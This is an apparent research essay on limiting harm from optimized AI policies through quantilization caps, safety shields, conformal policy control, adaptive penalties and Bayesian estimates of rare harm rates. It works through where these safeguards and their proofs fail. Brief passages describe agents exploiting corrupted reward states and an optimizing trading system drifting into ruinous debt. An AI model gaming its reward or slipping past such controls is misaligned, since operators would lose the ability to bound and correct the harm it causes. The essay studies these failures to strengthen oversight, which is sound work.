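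### Counting harms caused by single decisions

Many harms result from one bad decision, such as deleting the customer records. For these, operators can add up probabilities of harm instead of logarithms of caps.

Suppose that at decision t, whatever has happened so far, an action drawn from the base policy would cause harm with probability at most pₜ. If the rule sets a cap of cₜ, the optimized policy causes harm at that decision with probability at most pₜcₜ. The expected number of harms is the sum of these probabilities, averaged over the histories that might occur, so

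expected number of harms ≤ the largest possible value of p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

The decisions don't have to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when its terms affect one another. The caps may depend on earlier results as long as the rule sets each cap before the system draws the action. If the rule keeps the sum of the caps below K on every trajectory, the probability of at least one harm is also at most K.

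With 1,000 decisions at 1 bit each and a base harm rate of 1 in a million per decision, the per-decision bounds sum to 1,000 × 2 × 0.000001 = 0.002, twice the figure for imitation alone. The trajectory bound multiplies the base probability for the whole run, about 0.001, by 2^1000. The result is far above 1, so the bound provides no information.

Reverting to the base policy uses nothing from the trajectory total, but it adds to this sum because every imitated decision contributes p. If the total tolerance is 0.01, 100 decisions at a cap of 100 use all of it, and another 10,000 decisions of pure imitation would double the expected harm. To keep the sum within a fixed total, a rule therefore has to reserve p for each remaining decision, and no finite total can cover a deployment with no end date.

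Bits are also a poor unit for this kind of total. If a system spreads 1,000 bits evenly over 1,000 decisions, the sum is 0.002. If it uses 10 bits on each of 100 decisions and imitates for the other 900, the sum is (100 × 1,024 + 900) × 0.000001, or about 0.10. Both plans use 1,000 bits, but the second allows about 50 times as much harm.

### Harms that build up over several decisions

MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer paper illustrated unintended outcomes with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A trader can do serious damage with a single order, such as one with a misplaced decimal point, and the sum of harm probabilities covers that case.

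A crash could also result from a thousand individually unremarkable sales. If human traders sell about half the time and selling scores well, a system restricted to the top half of their actions may sell every time. No single order causes harm, so the sum of harm probabilities can be zero even as a thousand consecutive sales go from practically impossible to certain. The trajectory bound covers this harm, but it is useful only if operators know that human traders cause such a crash with a probability well below 1 in 2^1000, and no record of human trading could establish that.

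We can combine the two methods for harms that take a limited number of consecutive decisions. Suppose that from any point in the run, the base policy has at most a 1 in a million chance of causing the harm within its next k decisions. The caps multiply within each stretch of k decisions, and the resulting probabilities add across stretches. The table applies this to 1,000 decisions at 1 bit each.

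| Decisions needed to cause the harm | Factor for each stretch | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Up to 5 in a row | 32 | about 3% |
| Up to 10 in a row | 1,024 | over 100%, so no guarantee |
| Any combination of the 1,000 | 2^1000 | no guarantee |

Before choosing a cap, operators therefore have to judge how many decisions it would take to cause a harm. If they assume that one is enough when the real danger is a sequence of ten, they will have false confidence in a cap that was calculated correctly but for the wrong kind of harm.

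### The base policy has to stay safe wherever the system goes

The sum of harm probabilities depends most heavily on the assumption that p holds whatever has happened so far. It must hold in every situation the optimized system can reach, not just on average over the situations the base policy usually meets. Jessica Taylor's original analysis of repeated decisions avoided this problem by treating them as a series of independent games whose harms add up, so that one choice could not make the next more dangerous.

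Suppose the human traders cause a ruinous loss with 1 order in a million on average. They rarely borrow much, but when they do, 1 order in 100 is ruinous. Borrowing scores well, so a mildly optimizing system takes on a little more debt each week. None of these steps causes a loss. Once the system is deep in debt, reverting to the base policy does not help, because even perfect imitation of the traders carries a 1% risk of ruin per order, or about 63% over 100 orders. A learned imitation may be even more dangerous, because heavy debt is the kind of unfamiliar situation that Cohen and colleagues warned about.

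The trajectory bound does not need this assumption. It compares complete runs, so it already accounts for the increased chance of getting into debt and for whatever happens afterwards. The drawback of covering these effects is the exponential factor.

If the operators know how the environment responds to each action, they can instead limit how often the system visits each state. In a Markov decision process, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, they can calculate the share of time each policy spends in each state, usually giving less weight to the distant future. If the optimized policy's share is never more than c times the base policy's, any expected harm that depends only on the current state rises by at most a factor of c. For example, if the base policy matches traders who spend 1 day in 100,000 deep in debt, an optimized policy with c = 2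 would spend at most 1 day in 50,000 that deep in debt, however many decisions it makes.

This form of quantilization is more complicated than drawing from the top fraction of actions, because a policy can't choose freely how to divide its time among states. An algorithm can still find the policy with the best guaranteed result in polynomial time, but it requires the transition probabilities, which aren't needed to cap each action. The states must also contain everything that affects the harm. If a crash depends on the last thousand orders, each state must include all of them, and the number of states becomes unmanageable.

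*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) checks where each action would lead. A task policy proposes an action, and a shield, a program that can override the policy, calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the system takes that action and follows a backup policy from then on. If the probability is below the allowance for that step, εₜ, the system takes the action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses. This budget limits harm directly and does not cap selection. It also deals directly with the problem of debt, because an action that leads into a dangerous position carries a high risk even under the backup policy, so the shield blocks it.

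Their theorem bounds the total risk at ε for any task policy, provided that the backup policy's risk at the start is below ε and the allowances sum to at most ε. The proof has a gap because it doesn't count the risk from steps on which the backup policy acts. Suppose ε is 1% and the backup's first move fails with probability just below 1%, but otherwise leads to a state from which the backup carries no risk. If the first allowance is tiny, the shield overrides the task policy on that step, and the system takes on nearly 1% risk. The task policy can then use the remaining allowances, which may add nearly another 1%.

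The correct limit is the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances, and this limit can approach 2ε. While the backup policy acts, the expected value of its future risk stays constant, and each action by the task policy can raise that value by at most εₜ. Operators can repair the guarantee by requiring the initial risk and the allowances to sum to ε. This is the same correction as reserving p for imitated decisions, since the fallback policy has its own risk in both cases.

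Goodall and Belardinelli also discuss how to divide the total budget across steps. An equal allowance for each step is usually too conservative. Subtracting an action's entire future risk uses up the budget too quickly, because the same danger is counted again at later steps. They therefore subtract only each step's immediate risk. They tested the shield in four small environments, giving it the exact dynamics of each. It met the safety target in three and reached 95.1% against a target of 96% in the fourth, a shortfall within the margin of error.

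A shield that isn't given the exact dynamics has to learn them, which becomes impractical for rare harms. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee requires the system to try every action in every state a number of times proportional to (H/ε′)², where H is the number of steps within which danger must become apparent and ε′ is the precision needed. For H = 10 and ε′ = 0.00001, this is 10^12 trials of each action in each state, before multiplying by the number of states. Some of those trials would be of actions the shield is supposed to prevent.

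### Can a quantilizer set its own threshold?

All these totals remain valid under any rule for adjusting the caps, provided that the rule respects the total and the assumptions hold. They don't determine which rule is good. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) left open a version of this question, namely when a quantilizing agent could adapt its own threshold as it interacts with its environment. No later work seems to have answered it directly.

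In their model, the agent observes a high reward in some "corrupt" states where the true reward may be zero. The quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, the best choice of δ keeps the agent's long-run average reward within about 0.06 of the optimum, on a scale from 0 to 1.

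Their experiments suggest why an adaptive threshold would be useful. They used a small grid with one corrupt tile and one, two or four good tiles. With one good tile, the agent's average true reward was 0.38 at δ = 0.2 but only 0.05 at δ = 0.8, the theoretically recommended value. With four good tiles, all the thresholds they tried gave between 0.67 and 0.77. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes the observed reward, earned less than 0.04 in every case. The best threshold depended on the number of good tiles, which an agent would not know in advance.

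Agents that can't stay in one state have to choose among whole policies, and they might save bits by making that choice in a single draw. Drawing once from the top 1% of complete plans uses 6.6 bits however long the plans are, while drawing from the top 1% at every step uses 6.6 bits each time. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the highest-scoring policies may all lead to the same corrupt state, so picking one of them at random gives little protection. A single draw is safe only if the base distribution over complete plans has a known and low rate of harm. Everitt and colleagues propose a general agent that chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, though they consider it too demanding to implement.

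A more basic problem is that an agent that adapted its threshold using only the observed reward couldn't tell how much true reward it was getting. Everitt and colleagues show that every environment in their most general model has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that all the observations stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart however much experience it has, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. To adapt, it therefore needs either an assumption about how much corruption is possible or evidence from outside the reward signal. One source they recommend is a supervisor who can judge any state from a place where corruption can't occur.

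## How can data decide how far a policy may depart from its base?

Until now, the caps have depended on a base harm rate that someone had to supply. If people label each of a base policy's decisions as harmful or harmless, operators can calculate a cap from the labels instead. This works well when the harm appears many times in the data. When the harm is rarer, the calculated cap usually allows only imitation of the base policy.

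### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing a setting from past cases so that the expected loss on the next case stays within a tolerance α. *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate mobile apps, where a threshold on a score determines which steps the agent may carry out. With n labelled steps, the rule picks the highest threshold for which

(harmful steps that the threshold lets through + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

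With 999 labelled steps and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold may let through at most 9 harmful ones. The rule also counts the next step as harmful, because its outcome is not yet known, which makes 10 out of 1,000. The rule assumes that the old steps and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if they swap places. The new step is then equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The full proof also assumes that a more cautious setting never causes more harm.

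A cap on selection breaks both conditions. Raising the cap changes which actions the system takes, so the old cases no longer represent the new ones. Harm also need not rise steadily with the cap, since the system might take a risky shortcut under moderate selection but switch to a better option under stronger selection.

### Conformal Policy Control, step by step

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to caps on a policy. The method starts from a base policy whose true risk is within the tolerance and an optimized policy that may have any risk. Operators must be able to calculate the probability each policy assigns to an action.

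1. **Collect.** The base policy acts, and the operators record which actions caused harm. They train the optimized policy on part of the data and keep the rest for calibration.
2. **Clip.** For each value of a number β, a candidate policy gives action a a probability proportional to the smaller of π(a) and β × π₀(a), where π is the optimized policy and π₀ the base. A very small β reproduces the base policy and a very large one the optimized policy.
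3. **Reweight.** Each calibration action gets a weight w, the candidate's probability for it divided by the base policy's. If the candidate would take an action 50 times as often, its outcome counts 50 times.
4. **Search.** Starting from the smallest β, the operators calculate

   estimated risk = (sum of the weights of harmful actions + w_max) ÷ (sum of all weights + w_max)

   where w_max is the largest weight the next action could have. They stop at the first β whose estimate exceeds α and keep the one before it.
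5. **Deploy.** The system draws an action from the base policy and accepts it with probability π(a) ÷ (β × π₀(a)), or 1 if that is smaller. If it rejects the action, it draws again.

In later rounds, the operators weight the data against a mixture of all the policies that produced it.

Suppose a base policy caused harm in 100 of 10,000 labelled decisions, and the tolerance is 2%. The quantilizer bound would allow a cap of only 2, because all the harm might lie in the actions the optimizer favours. A candidate that draws from the best 2% of base actions gives 200 of the labelled decisions a weight of 50 each and the rest a weight of zero. If 2 of those 200 were harmful, the estimated risk is (2 × 50 + 50) ÷ (10,000 + 50), or 1.5%, and the candidate passes. The system can then select 25 times as strongly as the worst-case bound allows, because the labels show roughly where the harm lies. If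 4 of the 200 were harmful, the estimate would be 2.5% and the candidate would fail.

Clipping the likelihood ratio at β leaves probabilities that sum to some number ψ below 1, and rescaling them raises the true cap to β/ψ. Suppose an optimized policy draws from the best 1% of actions 99% of the time and otherwise imitates the base. With β = 10, ψ is about 0.11 and the true cap is 91. A true cap of 10 needs a β of about 0.11. The risk estimates use the rescaled probabilities, so they aren't affected, but an operator could easily mistake β for the true cap and greatly underestimate how far the policy may depart from the base.

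The ratio β/ψ is also the average number of draws from the base policy needed for each accepted action. When β is large, drawing from the optimized policy and rejecting the actions it most over-favours usually takes fewer draws, an average of 1/ψ per accepted action.

### Why picking the boldest policy that looks safe is biased

Choosing the most aggressive candidate whose estimated risk is within the tolerance can lead operators to deploy an unsafe policy, because some estimates will be too low by chance. Suppose ten candidates each cause harm in 6% of decisions, and the tolerance is 5%. If each candidate is tested on a separate set of 100 decisions, it has a 44% chance of showing five harms or fewer, so the chance that at least one of the ten looks safe is 99.7%. Sharing calibration data between candidates makes their errors related, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

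Searching upwards from the cautious end stops operators from skipping a failing candidate to reach a bolder one that passed by luck. The w_max term adds a margin by treating the next action as harmful and as heavily favoured as possible. Some bias can remain even with both precautions. For a version where the setting changes the loss directly, Prinster and colleagues construct an example with three cases in which the expected loss is still 1.5 times the tolerance. Each case does worst at exactly the setting that the search picks when that case is missing from the data.

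Their theorem therefore includes a term for instability:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

Here B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) independently found that the guarantee depends on this kind of stability when the setting changes the loss.

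The guarantee is an average over situations and possible calibration datasets, so a particular action may still be unsafe, and so may the β chosen from an unlucky dataset. The guarantee also assumes that the mix of situations the system encounters stays the same.

### What the experiments found

Prinster and colleagues first tested the cautious search without using it to cap a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 medical questions, and GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims. The search chose a confidence threshold for removing doubtful claims, and the loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. Over 25 random splits of the data, this share stayed at or below every tolerance from 0.5% to 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

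The second experiment capped a policy that chose which data to learn from. On three datasets (robot-arm movement, aerofoil noise and medical spending), a model began with 48 records and the policy chose ten more, favouring those with the most uncertain predictions. The researchers made unusual records likely to count as infeasible, so this preference made violations more likely. The method held violations to the 20% tolerance while prediction error fell, in some cases below the error without a cap.

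The third used a language model with 14 million parameters to propose improved sequences of 32 symbols, scored by a synthetic function that imitates protein design. Training on preferences over 20 rounds led the model to propose riskier sequences, and without a cap more than 80% of them broke the function's rules and were worthless. Capping kept this rate under control while scores rose. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no cap at all, probably because the system wasted fewer evaluations on sequences that broke the rules.

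That last finding shows that a cap's benefits can make up for its drawbacks when failures use up resources. But a tolerance above 60% is "moderate" only when a failure wastes just one evaluation. The lowest tolerance in the experiments was 0.5%, which is 50 times the 1 in 10,000 in the server example.

### Harms too rare to appear in the data

Even if all n cases are harmless, the +1 in conformal risk control makes the estimate 1/(n + 1), so the rule can't certify a lower tolerance. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes this limit in its theorem as a condition on α. Certifying a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 harmless cases, and 1 in a million takes at least 999,999.

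Reweighting increases the minimum amount of data the operators need. With no harms in the data, Conformal Policy Control estimates the risk as w_max divided by the sum of all weights plus w_max. The weights average about 1, so they sum to about n, and under a true cap of c the largest weight is c. The estimate is therefore about c/(n + c), and to keep it at or below α, the operators need n to be at least about c(1/α − 1).

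| Tolerance | Imitation only | True cap of 10 | True cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 99,990 | 999,900 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 9,999,990 | 99,999,900 |

The table gives the number of harmless base decisions needed, which is about a million for a cap of 100 and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. For the same cap, the quantilizer bound requires a base harm rate of about 1 in a million. Labels can replace the assumed rate, but only if there are enough of them to detect a rate that low. If the true rate is 1 in a million, a million decisions will include at least one harm 63% of the time. A single harm with a weight of 100 doubles the estimate, and the cap fails.

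With too little data, the adjustment makes the method more cautious. With 1,000 harmless decisions and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, even imitation has an estimated risk of about 1 in 1,000, so no β passes and the method returns the base policy. The data haven't shown that policy to be safe enough, so its safety depends entirely on the starting assumption. Standard conformal risk control requires a stronger fallback. *NL2RCtrl* (2026), which applies it to controllers built from written requirements, assumes that the most cautious setting keeps the loss within the tolerance in every case.

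In practice, Prinster and colleagues estimate w_max as the largest weight in a sample of proposed actions, so the method may understate the risk of rare harms if the sample misses actions with larger weights. With 100,000 harmless decisions and a sample maximum of 10, the risk estimate is just under 1 in 10,000 and the candidate passes. If an action outside the sample has a weight of 100, the estimate should have been about 1 in 1,000. When all the calibration data come from the base policy, operators could avoid this error by using β/ψ as w_max, because no weight can exceed it.

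The instability term is a bigger problem. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, B is 1, so the term is almost exactly ε. Suppose replacing one case with a harmful one would cut β from 100 to 1, a relative change of 99, and the probability of such a replacement is 1 in 10,000. Then ε is about 0.01, and the theorem guarantees only that the risk is at most about 1%, a hundred times the tolerance. The actual risk may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show that. Other general bounds are no tighter at this scale. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that choosing among m settings can add a risk of order √(log m ÷ n). For 100 settings and a million cases, that is about 0.2% before constants.

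### Penalties that respond to measured harm

A feedback controller doesn't certify a cap before using it. It subtracts a penalty for harm from the system's reward, raises the weight of the penalty while measured harm is above a target, and lowers it otherwise. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, used one to train a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. After every training step, the weight λ becomes

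λ + 0.5 × (measured rate − target)

with the result kept between 0 and 10. The measured rate is a moving average of an automatic scorer's estimates that responses are harmful. A second weight limits refusals of legitimate requests in the same way. In the main experiment both targets were 10%.

With ordinary training, the model gave harmful answers to 8.9% of 1,037 adversarial prompts kept out of training. Adding the controller lowered this rate only to 7.6% when it used the scorer's raw estimates. When Han corrected the estimates using labelled responses, the rate fell to 4.8%, and the model refused at most 2% of 400 harmless queries.

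The correction mattered because the controller acts only on the measured rate. If the scorer overstates a rate by b, the true rate settles at the target minus b. Han's scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the 10% target would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. The weight on refusals therefore kept climbing, even though the model refused only about 2% of legitimate requests. The pressure to refuse less also worked against the harm penalty. Understating a rate switches the controller off. When Han cubed another scorer's estimates, which lowers them without changing their order, the harm penalty fell to zero in all three training runs. Harm ended at about 12%, no better than without a budget.

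Even with an accurate scorer, the controller guarantees only that if the weight settles between its limits, the measured average on the training prompts will equal the target. It doesn't guarantee how soon this will happen, and in a run with a 5% target, the measured rate was still 9% after 80 steps. The rate may also differ on other prompts or after deployment.

The controller is nearly useless for rare harms. Han's corrected estimates still had an average error of about 1 percentage point, which is 100 times a target of 1 in 10,000. Even with a perfect scorer, each harmless batch of 32 responses would lower the weight by 0.00005, and one harmful response would raise it by about 0.016. The weight therefore holds steady only if harm keeps occurring about once in 10,000 responses. If none occurs for long enough, the penalty disappears, whether or not the policy has become safer.

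A penalty that meets a limit on average can also exceed it in individual runs. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compared ways of limiting how many tokens (units of text) an AI agent uses. A penalty tuned to meet the budget on average exceeded it in 91.5% of simulated runs, while a gate that checked each action against the remaining budget never did.

### Thresholds from the remaining budget

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, applies such a gate to simulated driving. Before each action, it calculates

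threshold = (remaining budget ÷ remaining steps) × traffic factor

The traffic factor is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. The car takes the proposed action if its estimated cost is within the threshold, and takes a fallback action otherwise. The cost measures how close the car comes to other vehicles, because collisions are too rare in short simulations to guide each decision. Across four driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%.

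Tomashevskiy proves that the total estimated cost stays within the budget if a fallback with a low enough cost always exists and the thresholds sum to no more than the budget. The rule can break the second condition, because unspent budget carries forward and raises later thresholds. The total still stays within the budget, because an action's estimated cost never exceeds its share of what remains. The proof covers only estimated costs, and the fall in collisions is an experimental result.

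The same rule would permit too much risk if operators deducted only the harm they observed. Suppose they allow a total harm probability of 1% over 1,000 steps, and deduct nothing after each harmless step. The permitted risk starts at 1 in 100,000 and rises to 1% on the last step. A system that uses its full allowance at every step has a 7.2% chance of causing harm. To stay within the 1% limit, the operators must deduct the risk of each action whether or not harm follows. They can then safely carry forward any allowance the system didn't use.

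### Reviewing the evidence more than once

Operators who adjust a budget during deployment look at the data repeatedly, and an ordinary statistical test isn't valid if they can stop whenever the result favors them. Suppose they will raise the cap if they can show that the harm rate is below 5%, and accept a 5% chance of being wrong. For a single planned review, 59 harmless decisions are enough, because a system with a harm rate of 5% gets through 59 decisions without harm only 4.8% of the time. If they instead review 59 new decisions every month and raise the cap after any review that finds no harm, the same system has a 45% chance of getting its cap raised within a year.

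An e-process is a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often people check it. In this example, it starts at 1, and the operators multiply it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, after each harmless decision and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, after each harmful one. The average multiplier is 1 if the harm rate is exactly 5% and less than 1 if the rate is higher. At harm rates of 5% or more, the e-process is therefore a supermartingale, like the quantity behind the privacy filter of Whitehouse and colleagues. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20.

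The operators can now check after every decision and raise the cap as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 73 harmless decisions, compared with 59 for the single review, and each harm adds about 39 more. They can also run a separate e-process against every possible harm rate and discard each rate whose score reaches 20. The remaining rates form a confidence sequence, a range that, with a probability of at least 95%, contains the true rate at every review. A privacy odometer must similarly be valid at all steps at once.

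Testing several caps requires a further correction. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) keeps one e-process for each threshold that a deployed language model might use, divides the permitted failure probability among the thresholds, and uses the highest one that has passed its test. With ten thresholds, each score in the example would have to reach 200, which takes 129 harmless decisions. Each round's calculation can use only information available before that round's outcome, just as a cap must be set before the system draws an action.

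Conformal Policy Control limits the expected loss at each round, but not the probability that the cap is too high at some round. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) keeps the risk below its target at all times with high probability, but it requires more caution when data are scarce. If the distribution of cases changes, the method also requires the ratio of each case's new probability to its old one. Operators can calculate this ratio when only the policy has changed, because they know the probabilities under both policies, but they usually can't when the environment has changed too.

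## How should observed outcomes change the estimated harm rate?

Confidence sequences use only recorded outcomes, but operators often have evidence from before deployment, such as how often a similar system failed. Bayesian inference lets them use both. They start with a prior distribution over possible harm rates, and after each outcome they shift probability towards the rates that made that outcome more likely. The data soon outweigh the prior when harms are common, but if no harm has occurred, the estimated harm rate, and therefore the optimization budget, depends mostly on the prior.

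### Updating a beta prior

Suppose operators watch the base policy at work, and each decision has the same unknown probability p of causing harm, independently of the others. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). After r harms in n decisions, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + r, b + n − r). Its mean is

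estimated harm rate = (a + r) ÷ (a + b + n)

The prior has the same effect as a + b earlier decisions, of which a were harmful. Neither number has to be whole.

In the server example, the tolerance is 1 in 10,000, and the cap is the tolerance divided by the estimated rate. The table shows the cap for each of three priors after 10,000 decisions without harm, and what the cap becomes if the next decision causes harm.

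| Prior | Estimate after 10,000 clean decisions | Cap | Estimate after one harm | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 (0 bits) | 1 in 5,000 | none |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 20,000 | 2 (1 bit) | 1 in 6,700 | none |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | 1 in a million | 100 (6.6 bits) | 1 in 9,900 | none |

"None" means that even imitation exceeds the tolerance, though under Beta(0.01, 1) only by about 1%.

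The same clean record can thus restrict the system to imitation or let it select from the top 1% of actions, because with no harms the numerator of the estimate is a, which the operators chose before they saw any data. One harm brings the three estimates within a factor of two of each other, because the numerators become 2, 1.5 and 1.01. The lowest estimate rises about a hundredfold, and the operators would need about a million more clean decisions to regain the 6.6 bits that estimate had allowed.

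Statisticians commonly use Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution, and Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, as "noninformative" priors, meant to add as little as possible to the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that this label is misleading when the data contain no occurrences of an event, because the two priors then lead to quite different conclusions. The paper also points out that both priors give even odds that the rate is above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe about a serious harm.

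Beta(0.01, 1) is harder to recognize as extreme. Its median is about 10^−30, and it gives an 87% probability to rates below 1 in a million. But it looks pessimistic because its mean is about 1%, far above the tolerance, and it looks weak because it counts as only about one earlier decision. Xue, Zito and Miller (2024) explain why the mean and median are so far apart in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*. When the mean of a beta distribution is close to zero, reducing a + b hardly spreads the distribution out. Most of the probability moves even closer to zero, and the mean ends up far out in the upper tail. They recommend choosing, among the beta distributions with a given variance, the one with the highest density at the rate the user has in mind.

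### A mean and an upper bound can give different budgets

Operators could base the cap on a cautious upper limit for the harm rate instead of its mean. For the first two priors, this tightens the cap, as expected. After 10,000 clean decisions, the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1 in 3,300 under Beta(1, 1) and below 1 in 5,200 under Beta(0.5, 0.5). A cap based on either limit would be too tight to allow even imitation.

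Under Beta(0.01, 1), the 95% limit is about 1 in 3 million, which is lower than the mean, so operators who switched to it to be cautious would raise the budget from 6.6 bits to 8.2. A 99% limit would be about 1 in 38,000 and permit only 1.9 bits. The mean is higher than the 95% limit because most of the expected harm comes from a small chance that the rate is much worse than it looks, and the 95% limit leaves that chance out. If the rate is in the worst 1% of this posterior, a cap of 100 could allow harm in 1 decision in 380 or more often.

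Whether operators should use the mean or the upper limit depends on how they state their tolerance. If they limit the probability that the next decision causes harm, they need the mean, because that probability is at most the cap times the average of p over everything they consider possible. If they want to be 95% sure that the long-run rate is acceptable, they need the upper limit.

Winkler and colleagues argue for reporting the whole posterior and being "candid" about it. Their main example is Casey, a newborn who was the first to test positive for a metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three, a standard rule of thumb, puts the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate at 3/13,000. Using that limit as the rate gives Casey a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the posterior mean from a prior based on expert opinion gives 5.3%. Overstating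 the false-positive rate makes a real illness look less likely, even though it seems prudent. Similarly, operators who overstated a harm detector's false-alarm rate would find it easier to dismiss a real alarm.

The shape of a prior still matters when the prior is informative. In another example, Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. They fit a beta prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%, which gives Beta(0.042, 27.96). After the 167 patients, the estimated risk falls to 0.022%. Both judgments behind the prior are reasonable, but the prior also implies a 50% chance that the risk is below about 1 in 700 million. Nobody asserted this, and it is largely why 167 patients lower the estimate almost sevenfold.

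Frequent reviews do not require a correction, because the posterior depends on the outcomes and not on how often the operators look at them. However, the posterior gives a weaker guarantee than an e-process, which limits the chance of wrongly raising the cap at every harm rate above the permitted one. A conclusion with a posterior probability of 95% is correct 95% of the time only on average, over harm rates that occur as often as the prior assumes.

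### Conservative Bayesian inference

Specifying a full prior distribution means making many more claims than anyone can justify. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* that people usually defend convenient priors such as the beta by assuming that plentiful data will outweigh them, but that safety-critical systems with few or no failures don't supply such data. In conservative Bayesian inference, operators state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst conclusion.

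Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. The assessor states two beliefs about the probability p of a fatality per mile:

- With probability θ, p is no higher than an engineering goal ε.
- p is certainly no lower than some floor, because tyres and engines can fail however good the software is.

The assessor wants to be confident, after some miles of driving, that p is at most a required limit p\*, which is higher than ε. Their Theorem 1 shows that the worst prior has all its probability at just two points. If there have been no fatalities, it puts θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p\*, where the rate breaks the claim but is as compatible as possible with a clean record. For small rates, the number of clean miles needed to reach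 confidence C is then approximately

ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − θ)/θ ] ÷ (p\* − ε)

Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Suppose the goal is for a self-driving car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the car met the goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality, while one who was 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 275 million, so a conservative method that uses a prior can require less testing if the assessor is already confident that the car meets the goal.

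No amount of incident-free driving can support a claim that the harm rate is below the goal, ε. The assessor specified only the total probability θ that the rate is at or below ε, so all of that probability might lie at ε itself.

In the server example, suppose the operators want 95% confidence that the base harm rate is at most 1 in a million, which would justify a cap of 100. Their engineering goal is a rate of 1 in 10 million.

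| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 210,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

With 90% prior confidence and only 10,000 decisions with no observed harm, the lowest harm rate the operators can claim is about 1 in 13,000. That rate permits a cap of 1.3, or 0.4 bits.

### Reusing a worst case for a different question

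The worst prior depends on whether the operators want a 95% limit or the worst-case mean. If they wanted the mean in the last example, the beliefs and the record would stay the same, but the worst prior would put the doubtful 10% at about 1 in 9,600. That rate is high enough to do a lot of damage, yet it still has about a 35% chance of producing 10,000 clean decisions. A lower rate would add less expected harm, and the clean record would make a higher one too improbable to add more. The resulting mean is 1 in 250,000, which permits a cap of 25, or 4.6 bits.

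The prior that is worst for the claim of 1 in a million puts the doubtful 10% just above 1 in a million. If the operators had instead kept that prior because it had already been proved conservative, the posterior mean would be about 1 in 5.3 million and the cap about 530, some 21 times too high.

Zhao and colleagues warn against this mistake and give examples in both directions. Any errors it causes are optimistic, because the worst case is by definition at least as bad as the result from any other prior that fits the beliefs. They therefore argue that each use of conservative inference needs its own theorem and that intuition about what seems cautious is not enough.

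A budget based on expected harm needs the worst-case mean harm rate. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, calculate upper and lower limits on the mean rate of an event that has not yet happened, given the probability that the rate falls in each of several ranges. For the case of three ranges, they give approximate formulas simple enough for a robot to update the limits during a mission, and they demonstrate the method on an underwater vehicle that inspects and repairs offshore wind turbines. An adaptive budget could use the upper limit as its worst-case mean and update it in the same way.

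### What one failure does to the worst case

After a failure, the worst prior can move the trusted probability θ from the goal ε down to the floor, where a failure would have been almost impossible. The failure then counts as strong evidence against the good hypothesis. In one example from the 2020 study, with a single fatality and a stricter safety claim, the conservative method needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior.

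This makes the floor important, although it has almost no effect until a harm occurs. In the server example with 90% prior confidence, suppose the operators set the floor at 1 in a billion. One harm raises the number of decisions they need from 830,000 to about 7.7 million. With a floor of zero, no number of decisions would be enough after a harm, because the harm would rule out the good hypothesis.

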